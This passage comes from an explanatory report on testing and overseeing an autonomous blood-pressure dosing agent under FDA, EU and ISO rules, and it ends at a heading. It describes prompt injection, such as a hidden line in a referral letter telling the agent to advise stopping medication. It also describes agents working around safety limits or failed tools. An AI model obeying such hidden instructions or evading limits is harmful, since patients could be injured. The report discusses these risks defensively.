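Now suppose a clinician reviews every decision first and catches 80% of the errors. Four of the 20 wrong doses reach patients, and the expected harm falls to 0.2 patients a year, or one every five years. Removing the reviewer multiplies the harm by five. In general, the factor is 1/(1 − c), where c is the share of errors the reviewer catches.

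| Errors the reviewer catches | Patients harmed a year with review | Effect of removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | No change |
| 50% | 0.5 | Twice the harm |
| 80% | 0.2 | 5 times |
| 95% | 0.05 | 20 times |

To be as safe alone as it was with the 80% reviewer, the agent would have to reduce its errors from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000. All these figures are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions:

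- The agent makes equally many errors in both versions, and the reviewer adds none.
- The reviewer catches dangerous errors as often as harmless ones. If large overdoses are easier to spot, review prevents more than 80% of the harm.
- Nobody catches a wrong dose later. In practice, a pharmacist might, or the agent might notice the next readings.
- Review itself does no harm. A patient who waits two weeks for a busy doctor's approval has high blood pressure for two weeks longer.

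The catch rate matters most and is the hardest to know, since real reviewers may do far worse than 80%. Estimating the true figures from injuries takes a long time. If harms occur independently, the autonomous version has about a 37% chance of harming nobody in a given year, and the reviewed version about 82%. One year without harm is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer was unnecessary.

### Where the method strains

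The estimate above started from a known kind of error, but an agent can reach that error by more routes than anyone can list. If it uses one of five tools at each of eight steps, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible sequences, before counting differences in what the patient wrote. ISO 14971 covers only sequences that the maker can reasonably foresee, and foresight usually comes from experience with similar products. BSI warns that makers may lack such experience with AI and may overlook hazards as a result. Research offers limited help because, as Fan and colleagues found, studies of medical agents mostly measured task accuracy and less consistently assessed whether the agent chose the right tool, carried out its steps reliably or recovered from errors.

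The maker can avoid part of this problem by working backwards from the harm. The example agent can hurt a patient in only a few ways: with a wrong dose, a missing test, a bad message or a failure to respond. Of the 390,625 routes, every one that leads to an excessive dose must pass through the prescribing service, so a check there covers them all. ISO 14971 allows this approach, and for agents it is far better than trying to imagine every conversation.

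A fault in the agent can affect every patient at once, unlike the mistakes of one tired doctor, which affect some patients on some days. At 40,000 decisions a year, the agent makes about 110 a day. If a bad model update made every dose wrong, it would produce 200 wrong doses in under two days and, at the 5% rate, harm ten people. If that happened once in ten years and nothing else went wrong, the average would still be one patient a year. In a typical risk table, which rates the probability and severity of a single injury, this would look the same as one isolated accident a year, so the maker needs a separate estimate of the harm in the worst week.

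Tools can also fail in ways that the model handles badly. Suppose the prescribing service accepts a dose increase but its confirmation gets lost. The agent tries again, and the patient gets two increases. Ordinary programs have the same problem, and engineers solve it by giving each request a unique number so that the service rejects the repeat. But an agent might look for another way to finish the job instead of retrying, such as messaging the new dose directly to the patient. IEC 62304's rules for components that the maker did not develop include checking the supplier's list of known faults. This check works for a database, but no supplier can list the messages that its language model will misunderstand.

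#### Hostile instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding an instruction in a message or a scanned letter. A referral letter might contain a line in white type telling the agent to advise the patient to stop her tablets. A patient who wants a stronger drug might try a similar attack in the chat.

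ISO 14971 includes security risks, but its use of probability fits them poorly. An error rate of one in 2,000 describes accidents, whereas an attacker looks for the one message that works and sends it to every patient. For this reason, the FDA's cybersecurity guidance tells makers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead of estimating how often it will happen. TIR34971 also warns that makers may struggle to notice a compromised machine-learning model because these models are opaque.

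#### Several agents at once

A patient may have more than one agent. Suppose one agent adjusts a patient's blood pressure medication, and a hospital's heart-failure agent adjusts her water tablets, which also lower blood pressure. On Monday both agents receive a high reading and raise their doses. Each stays within its own protocol, but together they lower her blood pressure too far. The following week both reduce their doses, and her blood pressure climbs again.

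Each maker's hazard analysis could be sound, because ISO 14971 makes each maker responsible for its own device and nobody responsible for the two together. The example agent's maker can still treat another system's changes as a foreseeable event and have the agent hold its dose whenever someone has recently changed a related drug. That works only if the other agent promptly records its changes where the example agent can read them. The NHS England focus groups listed complex interactions between systems among the critical gaps in the current standards.

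### Limits on what an agent may do

The best way to address most of these problems is to restrict what the agent can do, regardless of how it reasons. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that each program gets only the permissions it needs. For the example agent, ordinary code outside the language model could enforce limits such as these.

| Action | Limit | What can still go wrong |
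|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Only the current patient's | The model misreads the record |
| Ordering tests | Two kinds of blood test, at most one order a fortnight | The agent omits a test |
| Changing a dose | One drug, within the protocol, at most once every four weeks | The protocol receives a false fact |
| Sending messages | Approved wording for doses and symptoms | The patient misunderstands, or no message arrives |
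| All dose changes together | Automatic stop if increases exceed twice the usual daily number | A smaller fault continues unnoticed |

These limits prevent the duplicate prescription and stop the bad update after about a day. They also limit the harm from prompt injection, because the hidden line in the referral letter cannot trigger a message that nobody approved. Filters for hostile text also help, but a maker should assume that some hostile text will get through.

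In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent hand over to a person when it crosses a preset clinical threshold, such as a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome. They also propose a separate module to review the agent's decisions for ethical problems and keep a record for auditors. The thresholds are the more dependable measure, provided that code outside the model enforces them. If the review module is another language model reading the same letter, the same hidden instruction may mislead both the agent and the module. The article is a short proposal and does not test either measure.

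Limits on an agent's actions cannot make it act when it should. If the model overlooks a patient's report of chest pain, or wrongly decides week after week that her readings are unreliable, she goes untreated even though the model has stayed within every permission in the table. The maker also needs controls that detect inaction, such as an alert to the practice when a patient's readings stay high for a month without a dose change. Factual errors by the model also remain a problem, as they were for UpDoc.

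Tighter limits also send more cases to clinicians, so a practice that bought the agent to save time will want the limits loosened. Each new permission then needs its own hazard analysis, including how it combines with existing permissions. For example, an agent that can read records and message patients is fairly harmless, but if someone also lets it email other organisations, a hidden instruction could make it send the records out.

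### Agent standards in preparation

Standards bodies have started work on agents, but most of it is at an early stage and little concerns health. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that the initiative covers industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. Identity matters for the two-agent problem because a prescribing service must be able to tell which agent sent an order and on whose authority. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the public could comment in March and April, and NIST planned to issue guidance afterwards.

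The most advanced of these projects at ISO and IEC is ISO/IEC 25880, on how organisations should arrange teamwork between people and AI systems. It is registered, and a working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence*. In June 2026, ISO (2026) opened a ballot on whether to start work on a "personalized behaviour coach using generative AI". This is the closest of the proposals to the example agent, although a coach does not prescribe. ISO (2026) also recorded an August proposal on managing the trustworthiness of agents, from the committee for distributed ledgers (the technology behind cryptocurrencies). IEC may also revise its report on degrees of autonomy in medical equipment. ISO (2025) listed a proposal for a revision with a target date of March 2026.

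The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is still defining its vocabulary for AI agents. Its *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* is due in late 2027, and the document's sponsors want it because ITU projects use inconsistent terms. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says a standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, which is too slow to keep pace with agents. The coaching proposal is on ISO's 36-month track, so even if members approved it promptly, the specification would probably not appear until 2029.

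## What evidence is required before an autonomous system is sold

A maker uses hazard analysis to work out how rare an agent's errors have to be. In the earlier estimate, the example agent would have to cut its wrong doses to one in 10,000 to match the safety of a reviewer who catches 80% of errors. The maker then has to demonstrate a low error rate before selling the product. Regulators have long experience of judging such evidence for software that reads images, but little for software that carries out a series of actions.

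### What regulators ask for now

In a January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks makers to explain where their data came from and how experts decided on the right answers. Makers should test the finished model on data not used to develop it, and report the results with confidence intervals and broken down by patient group. They should also state how much of the clinical workflow the device automates. The FDA sets no general pass mark, because an acceptable error rate depends on the device.

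The IMDRF published ten principles of good machine learning practice the same month. Most are ordinary good science, such as keeping training and test data apart and testing on patients who resemble the future users. The principle that makers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform as a team fits autonomous systems badly, because an agent that acts alone has no clinician to work with. The nearest equivalent for the example agent is the patient, who reports the symptoms and takes the tablets, so a maker could reasonably apply the principle to the patient and the agent.

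In the EU, the maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, which guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group divides into three parts for software. For the example agent, the maker would show that lowering blood pressure benefits patients, that the software processes readings and test results correctly, and that blood pressure improves in patients who use it. Decades of research have settled the first part. The maker proposes how much clinical evidence is enough for the rest, and the notified body can disagree. Class III devices and implants generally need a clinical investigation, but a Class IIb agent might be certified on existing data.

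In practice, makers often do much less testing than a trial would require. Law (2025) reports in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* that many AI devices on the US market have undergone mainly retrospective tests or static benchmarks. UpDoc, which adjusts insulin, reached the market with no clinical testing.

### Why one accuracy study suits a classifier better

A classifier assigns each input to one of a few categories. In the IDx-DR trial, the system produced one result from each patient's photographs, and the researchers compared that result with an expert grade. One patient's result had no effect on the next, so the trial amounted to 819 separate tests, one per patient.

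A fixed test set works less well for the example agent because the agent's actions change what it sees next. If it asks a patient about dizziness, no old record contains her answer. The agent can also reach a good final answer through a bad process. For example, an accuracy study would count it as a success if the agent read another patient's kidney result, which happened to be normal, and went on to choose the right dose.

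A maker also cannot list every input, and the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper says that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as Digital Health Insights reports. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA paper for its advisory committee, describes a related difficulty. The limits of a device's intended use are hard to confirm if nobody is sure what the device might produce. This complicates testing because a test set has to represent the intended use.

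#### Errors over twenty steps

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one task in five therefore contains an error, even though 99% sounds excellent.

| Reliability of each step | All of 5 steps succeed | All of 20 steps succeed | All of 50 steps succeed |
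|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A patient's confusing message might cause errors in several steps at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer tasks. If each of 20 steps has a 1% error rate, the share of tasks that succeed can range from 80%, when no two errors fall in the same task, to 99%, when all the steps fail together or not at all. Testing each step separately cannot narrow this range.

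Reliability also depends on how often an agent recovers from its errors. An agent that notices and corrects half of them has an effective reliability of 99.5% per step and completes about 90% of its tasks without a lasting mistake. A maker therefore needs to test whole tasks, including what happens after an error.

#### How many cases are enough

Suppose the maker wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. The maker needs enough cases to push that chance below 5%:

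0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000.

As a rule of thumb, the maker divides three by the failure rate it wants to rule out to get the number of cases the system must complete without a failure. For the hazard analysis's target of one failure in 10,000, that is about 30,000 cases.

An agent that is safe enough can still fail this requirement. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 3,000 cases is three times as safe as the first target demands, yet it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a 3,000-case test. The maker can plan a larger test that allows one failure, but that test needs roughly 4,750 cases.

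These cases also have to be independent. If a company generates 3,000 simulated patients by changing the names and ages in 50 stories, and the agent handles every version of a story alike, the company has effectively run only 50 tests, and 50 successes rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

### The FDA's competency-based proposal

A generative AI device cannot be tested on every possible input, so the FDA is considering a competency-based approach in its discussion paper, "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Medical schools similarly cannot test a student on every patient she will meet, so they examine her knowledge and skills and then watch her at work. Similar ideas already appear in the medical literature, including proposals to license AI much as states license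 doctors, and the FDA cites several of them, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

The approach combines benchmarking, which is large-scale testing outside the clinic, with clinical confirmation, which checks the device in real or realistic care. How much of each a maker must do would depend on the device's risk, which the FDA would judge on its two axes of activity and consequences. These are ideas for comment, and the FDA states that the paper does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications.

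The agency would test the final product as the maker intends to deploy it, not just the foundation model. The law firm WSGR explains that prompting, document retrieval, guardrails, workflow and user interface can all change how a device performs. Suppose the example agent's maker instructs the model to keep every message under 30 words so that patients will read it. The model may then leave out the warning that a patient who faints should stop driving, even if it would include that warning in a longer message. The model's score on a medical exam would not reveal this omission.

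A drawback of testing the deployed product is that two makers that use the same model cannot share one set of results, and each result applies to only one version of the product.

#### The ten benchmarking elements

The FDA lists ten elements, which Innolitics describes in detail. The maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The tests in the right-hand column below are invented examples for the blood-pressure agent.

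| Element | What the FDA wants to probe | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm | A patient mentions chest pain in passing in her fourth message |
| Staying within scope | Hostile prompts, emotional pressure and drift in long conversations; refusing too much also fails | A patient pleads for a stronger drug |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | A patient asks about a target on which guidelines differ |
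| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, interactions and special groups | A patient reports that she is pregnant |
| Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, without settling on an explanation too soon | A patient writes only "feeling off" |
| Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, units and implausible values | A patient types "13/8", meaning 130/80 |
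| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language and automation bias | Patients repeat a dose instruction in their own words |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs and long conversations | The same symptom arrives in 50 wordings |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents and literacy | Patients who are still learning English report symptoms |
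| Agentic conduct | Safe planning, tool errors and human checkpoints | The laboratory system returns last year's result |

The first three elements concern safety, and the next four concern clinical proficiency. The eighth and ninth, robustness and performance across groups, concern generalisability. The tenth would apply only to agents. Covington points out that the FDA has not proposed a separate regulatory framework for agents.

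The list is much better than a single accuracy figure because it treats several ways of being unhelpful as failures. An agent that refers everyone to a doctor would do badly on the first two elements, even though it never gives dangerous advice.

### Testing how an agent acts

The agentic element covers whether a device plans within safe limits, detects errors in its tools and stops for a person before taking an irreversible action.

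To test planning, an evaluator can design tasks in which the quickest way to reach the goal is to break a safety limit. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is high, the protocol requires a recent kidney test before any dose increase, and the laboratory is closed for the week. A safe agent waits or refers the patient, while an unsafe one might look for an older result to satisfy the rule. Even if ordinary code blocks the increase, the evaluator should count the attempts, because when an agent often tries to break a limit, safety depends entirely on that code having no gaps.

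To test the second ability, evaluators can break the tools on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. The laboratory system might return nothing, an old result or another patient's result. The prescribing service might accept an order but lose the confirmation. Plausible wrong answers make a better test than an empty response, which is easy to notice. Evaluators should also include many runs where everything works, because an agent that suspects every result would send the practice an alert for every patient.

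Scoring also has to cover what the agent does after a step fails. It might recognise that an order failed and then place it twice, or report success because an earlier step went well. Evaluators need a log of every tool call to see these errors, because the conversation with the patient may look normal.

Human checkpoints are the most difficult part. A system is not autonomous for any action that a person must approve beforehand, so how much autonomy the FDA would accept depends largely on which actions count as "irreversible". An agent can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it, and can reverse a dose increase at the next adjustment. But nobody can take back a tablet the patient has already swallowed, or undo a broken hip if the tablet makes her faint and fall.

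The requirement is more workable if the need for a clinician's review depends on how much harm a mistake could do before anyone can correct it, rather than covering every dose change, as a strict reading would. A small increase in a familiar blood-pressure drug would usually need no checkpoint, but giving a clot-dissolving drug would. The maker could then test whether the agent stops at every checkpoint that the hazard analysis requires, including when a patient is in a hurry and urges it to go on.

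### Who grades the answers

Many of these tests have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether, for example, a reply to a frightened patient was safe. The maker benefits from lenient grading. Under the FDA's proposed principles, the maker would set its methods and passing scores before testing, and would either base the scoring rules on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them. The graders would be independent of both the maker and the company that developed the model.

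An AI grader may also be able to serve as the expert adjudicator. The FDA's paper states that the independence requirement still applies "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, which builds such graders for its clients, reads this as permission to use one if it is independent, suited to the clinical field and checked against a sample graded by people. It suggests that experts might annotate 1,000 of 10,000 reports and an AI grader trained on those might do the rest.

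AI graders make tests of several thousand cases affordable, and some evidence suggests they work. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI collected 5,000 health conversations and had 262 doctors write the criteria for judging replies. Its AI grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another, though that agreement was far from perfect. But OpenAI used its own model to grade other OpenAI models, which would not satisfy the FDA's principle.

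If the grader misses one failure in ten, independently of everything else, the maker needs about 3,330 clean cases instead of 3,000, a small increase. Errors that the grader and the device share are a greater problem. If both interpret "everything went grey when I stood up" as a remark about the weather, no number of cases will uncover the error. Using a grader from another company helps only partly, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

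Human graders should check a random sample of the answers that the AI grader passed, as well as those it flagged. If they check only the flagged answers, they will correct its false alarms but find none of the failures it missed.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The second half of the FDA's proposal is clinical confirmation. The agency lists five forms, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

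1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on the data of past patients. Makers may add synthetic cases where real data are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment runs it on live data but hides the output from those giving care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where it came from.
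5. In a prospective study, the device takes part in care and researchers follow what happens. Some of these would be randomised trials.

Lenz considers these methods reasonable and notes that all have precedents with other devices. They do not all work equally well for an agent, however. At 40,000 dose decisions a year, shadow deployment of the example agent would reach 3,000 decisions in about four weeks without risk to anyone. But an agent in shadow mode cannot ask the patient a question, and the doctor's decisions determine what happens next, so the test covers the agent's first decision much better than the sequence that would have followed. Repeated decisions about the same patient also aren't independent.

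Actors can supply the conversation that shadow mode lacks, but they tend to describe symptoms more clearly than real patients do, and they don't come with messy medical records. A maker could use actors to test the dialogue and shadow mode to test the agent's use of records and tools, and still not know how patients respond to the agent's decisions over several months.

Some questions about an autonomous system can be answered only by a prospective study. The FDA suggests that clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case", but it has not indicated how much testing it expects at each level of risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for examples of when shadow-mode evidence, gathered by running a system without letting it affect care, would be enough. Such evidence probably wouldn't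 be enough for an agent that changes doses on its own.

#### What a trial can and cannot show

The FDA asks how makers should choose endpoints and sample sizes when a study doesn't measure effectiveness in the traditional way. The example agent can be tested with a traditional endpoint, because researchers can compare average blood pressure between groups after six months. If the standard deviation between patients is 15 points, a trial with about 140 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

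The same trial would be far too small to measure rare errors. If the agent made six dose decisions for each of its 140 patients, it would make 840 in total. Even if none were wrong, the researchers could only rule out an error rate above about one in 280. A maker needs the trial to show that treatment works, and the much larger simulated and shadow tests to show that dangerous errors are rare.

#### Compared with whom?

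A study's result also depends on what the system is compared with. For open-ended outputs, the FDA mentions either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". The panel is harder to match, because several experts discussing a case will usually do better than one typical clinician working alone.

The agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care that patients would get without it. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, strongly favours this. The group argues that the alternative in rural and poor areas is often a wait of several months or no care at all.

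This argument is strong for devices that reach people who would otherwise go untreated. It also suits high blood pressure, where the usual alternative to the agent is a dose that nobody reviews for months. But a company that wins authorisation by showing that its product is better than a six-month wait can sell the same product to a practice with excellent care, where it may make care worse. The FDA could reduce that problem by limiting the intended use to the settings in the comparison, though the limit would be difficult to enforce.

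### What tests of medical agents have found

Most research on medical agents is done outside the clinic. The 557 studies reviewed by Fan and colleagues relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small panels of experts. Fan and colleagues also cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care. Only 5% of those studies used data from real patient care, 95.4% treated accuracy as the main measure, and 1.2% assessed whether the models' confidence was justified.

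The test closest to the example agent's work is MedAgentBench, which Yixing Jiang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025. They built a virtual record system with data from 100 patients and the same kind of interface as real hospital software. Doctors wrote 300 tasks for it. In one, the model had to look up a patient's latest magnesium level and order a replacement dose if it was low.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of the tasks. It got 85% of the look-up tasks right but only 54% of those that required an action. Some failures were formatting errors, such as answering with a full sentence instead of a number. That model dates from 2024 and current ones are much more capable, so the scores are out of date. The size of the test is a more lasting limit, because completing all 300 tasks would only show that a model's failure rate is below about 1%, and the example agent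 needs a rate 100 times lower.

Other tests are even smaller. Fan and colleagues tested an oncology agent, built on GPT-4, on just 20 simulated cases. The agent could analyse pathology slides, outline tumours on scans and search the literature. It usually chose suitable tools and made much better decisions than GPT-4 alone.

Google's AMIE, a system for diagnostic conversations, has gone further through the FDA's five forms of evidence than most systems. In a randomised, blinded study with patient actors, it scored higher than primary care doctors on most measures of consultation quality. Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2026) then tested it with 100 real patients before their clinic appointments. A person supervised each conversation and never had to stop one. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, the rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as one in 33. AMIE also did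 not order or prescribe anything in the study.

#### Do scores predict clinical results?

In the best study so far of whether language models help people assess medical problems, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

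On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and often missed the correct suggestion when the model made one. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models were from 2024 and the participants weren't ill, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models or real patients. The result still casts doubt on any evaluation that relies on simulated patients, because they describe their symptoms much more helpfully than real people do.

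*First, Do NOHARM* (David Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated how harmful each possible recommendation would be. Scores on existing benchmarks correlated only moderately with safety (r = 0.61 to 0.64), so they explained about 40% of the differences in safety between models. The best models were safer than generalist doctors. About three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test.

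Omissions are particularly dangerous in an autonomous system because nobody else is looking at the case, and limits on the agent's permissions cannot prevent them. A test set for the example agent should therefore include many patients who need something done, and the scoring should treat doing nothing for them as a failure.

Together, these studies support the FDA's idea of adding a second stage after benchmarking, since a high benchmark score only shows that a device is worth testing in a clinic. A poor score is still a good reason to reject a device.

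### Objections to the proposal

#### Models may have seen the questions

A foundation model learns from a large part of the internet, which may include the test, so it can score well by recalling the answers. The FDA names this problem, called contamination, as a weakness of public benchmarks. It also names saturation, where nearly every model scores so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them, and the use of patients who don't represent the real population.

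The FDA describes benchmarks as published and reusable, so that reviewers can compare devices on the same test, and Innolitics welcomes this. But publishing the benchmarks partly undermines the proposal, because each publication gives the next generation of models another chance to learn the test.

The agency's possible remedy for contamination is to have qualified third parties keep sealed datasets and run some of the tests. That would work reasonably well if model companies could not keep the sealed questions, which is hard to ensure when a device sends every message through a model company's servers. Makers can also write new cases for each device. Contamination matters less for the agentic tests because evaluators can change which tool fails and when, so memorizing an earlier run helps little.

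#### The FDA may lack the authority

The FDA has left open whether it could adopt these ideas under existing law, and some lawyers doubt its authority over devices that do a doctor's work. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals appear to fit existing processes and that only the ideas about monitoring after sale may need new powers. She sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially verification and validation. Makers already have to verify that a device meets its specification and validate that it meets users' needs.

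That answer is convincing for premarket testing. Device makers must provide evidence that their devices are safe and effective, and the FDA has always helped decide what counts as evidence. The argument about doctors is more serious if the agency presents a passed test as a qualification to practise, because American states, not the FDA, license doctors.

Lenz objects, more practically, that the FDA does not explain how a maker should write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary, even though pass marks should come from those requirements. Hazard analysis can fill part of this gap. It produced the target of one wrong dose in 10,000, and a maker could derive a target for missed symptoms in the same way. It helps much less with qualities such as empathy, where the maker has no injury rate from which to set a pass mark.

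#### A device is not a doctor

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants makers to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate, under the conditions of intended use, and to report where the device is unreliable.

The analogy between testing an autonomous system and examining a doctor has limits. A doctor's exam covers a small sample of medicine, and it works because people who can answer hard questions can nearly always do the easy things too. A language model, however, may explain a rare drug interaction correctly and then misread a date. Doctors also take their final exams after other people have watched them work for years.

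But the FDA would choose the elements according to each device's intended use, and most of the Chamber's examples of specific tasks are already among the ten. The two sides disagree more about what a pass should mean than about testing. The FDA could settle much of this by reporting an error rate for each task. A practice buying the example agent would then see how often it misses a report of dizziness, instead of learning that it is "competent" in hypertension.

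*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers have told the FDA that responsibility should lie with the companies, which are best equipped to evaluate these devices. The providers are right about testing before sale, since no medical practice can run 30,000 simulated dose changes. Smaller companies may also struggle to run or pay for these tests, which partly explains why companies want the FDA to accept less evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

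## What human oversight requires and whether it works

Testing before sale cannot rule out every rare error, so the frameworks also rely on people to catch mistakes while a system is in use. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop an AI system. A doctor might approve each dose change before it happens, or review the agent's log at the end of the week. The example agent can change doses by itself only where the rules allow oversight to take place after the change.

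### Article 14 of the AI Act

The most detailed legal text is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028. It requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Makers either build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The maker has to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

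1. Understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. A doctor overseeing the example agent should know, for instance, if it tends to miss symptoms that patients mention in passing.
2. Remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions this particularly for systems that give people recommendations, so the clause suits an agent that waits for approval better than one that acts alone.
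3. Interpret the output correctly. For a dose change, the agent could display the readings, the kidney result and the patient's own words about her symptoms.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. A doctor can cancel the agent's prescription until the patient collects it.
5. Intervene, or press a stop button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For the example agent, that means more than switching off. Suddenly stopping some blood-pressure drugs can make the pressure shoot up, so the agent should leave current prescriptions in place and tell the practice that nobody is adjusting them.

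None of the five requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 does contain such a rule in its last paragraph, but only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule does not cover medical devices, so Article 14 allows the example agent to change doses as long as a doctor supervises effectively afterwards.

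The Act doesn't define "effectively" with a number, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the resulting choice between a checklist, which is simple but may show little about whether oversight works, and an experiment with real overseers, which takes far more resources and applies only to a particular setting. The example agent's maker could satisfy a checklist with a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, but a practice could have all of these and still catch no errors.

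### The data-protection rule on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Solely automated decisions that use health data require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

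Changing a dose is probably a significant decision, unlike sending a reminder, so in most cases the practice would need each patient's explicit consent before the agent could adjust her drugs. Once she has consented, nobody has to approve the changes in advance, but she can demand that a person intervene and can contest the decision. This supervision comes after the fact and depends on the patient noticing that something is wrong.

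A practice cannot avoid Article 22 by adding an approval button that doctors press automatically. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data-protection authorities, count human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might cover a version of the agent that only advises, if doctors almost always follow its advice. A doctor who accepts forty prescriptions unread keeps the agent from being an autonomous system, but the decisions are probably still solely automated under data-protection law.

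On 5 February 2026, Britain relaxed its version of the rule from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). But the law firm Wiggin points out that strict limits remain for special category data, which includes health data, so the example agent gains little. The British test is whether a person was meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, reports evidence in its impact assessment that organisations apply this test inconsistently (ICO, 2026). LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for public bodies, asks for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent".

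### Guidance from the WHO and European device authorities

The WHO's 2021 ethical principles state that people should remain in control of health care systems and medical decisions. In 2024, the WHO added guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in text, images and other data and produce several kinds of output. This guidance, part of *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, warns that clinicians may overlook a model's errors or leave difficult choices to it. It also recommends independent audits after release but does not require approval of every action.

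"Control of medical decisions" could mean that a doctor signs each prescription, or that doctors wrote the protocol the software follows. The maker of the example agent would prefer the second, looser reading. That reading is defensible for the size of a dose step, which the doctors decided in advance, but harder to defend when the language model decides whether "a bit swimmy this morning" means dizziness, because no doctor made that decision.

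In June 2025, European authorities published joint guidance on the AI Act and the device regulations (MDCG, 2025). It recommends that systems have built-in limits they cannot override and that they respond to their human operators. For a highly autonomous surgical robot, it recommends a design that does not allow people to intervene in critical parts of an operation if doing so would leave the patient at risk. This conflicts somewhat with its advice to allow intervention in critical decisions, but it is sensible, because a surgeon who takes over halfway through a cut may do more damage than the robot would have done. Under the guidance, a device may therefore sometimes act with no possibility of live intervention.

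Its most useful idea for agents is that human oversight can count as a risk control, like an alarm. ISO 14971 requires makers to verify that their risk controls work. If a maker's hazard analysis assumes that doctors catch 80% of wrong doses, the maker should be able to show that they do. That catch rate would provide a numerical measure of whether oversight is working "effectively", the term used in Article 14.

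### Whether clinicians catch errors

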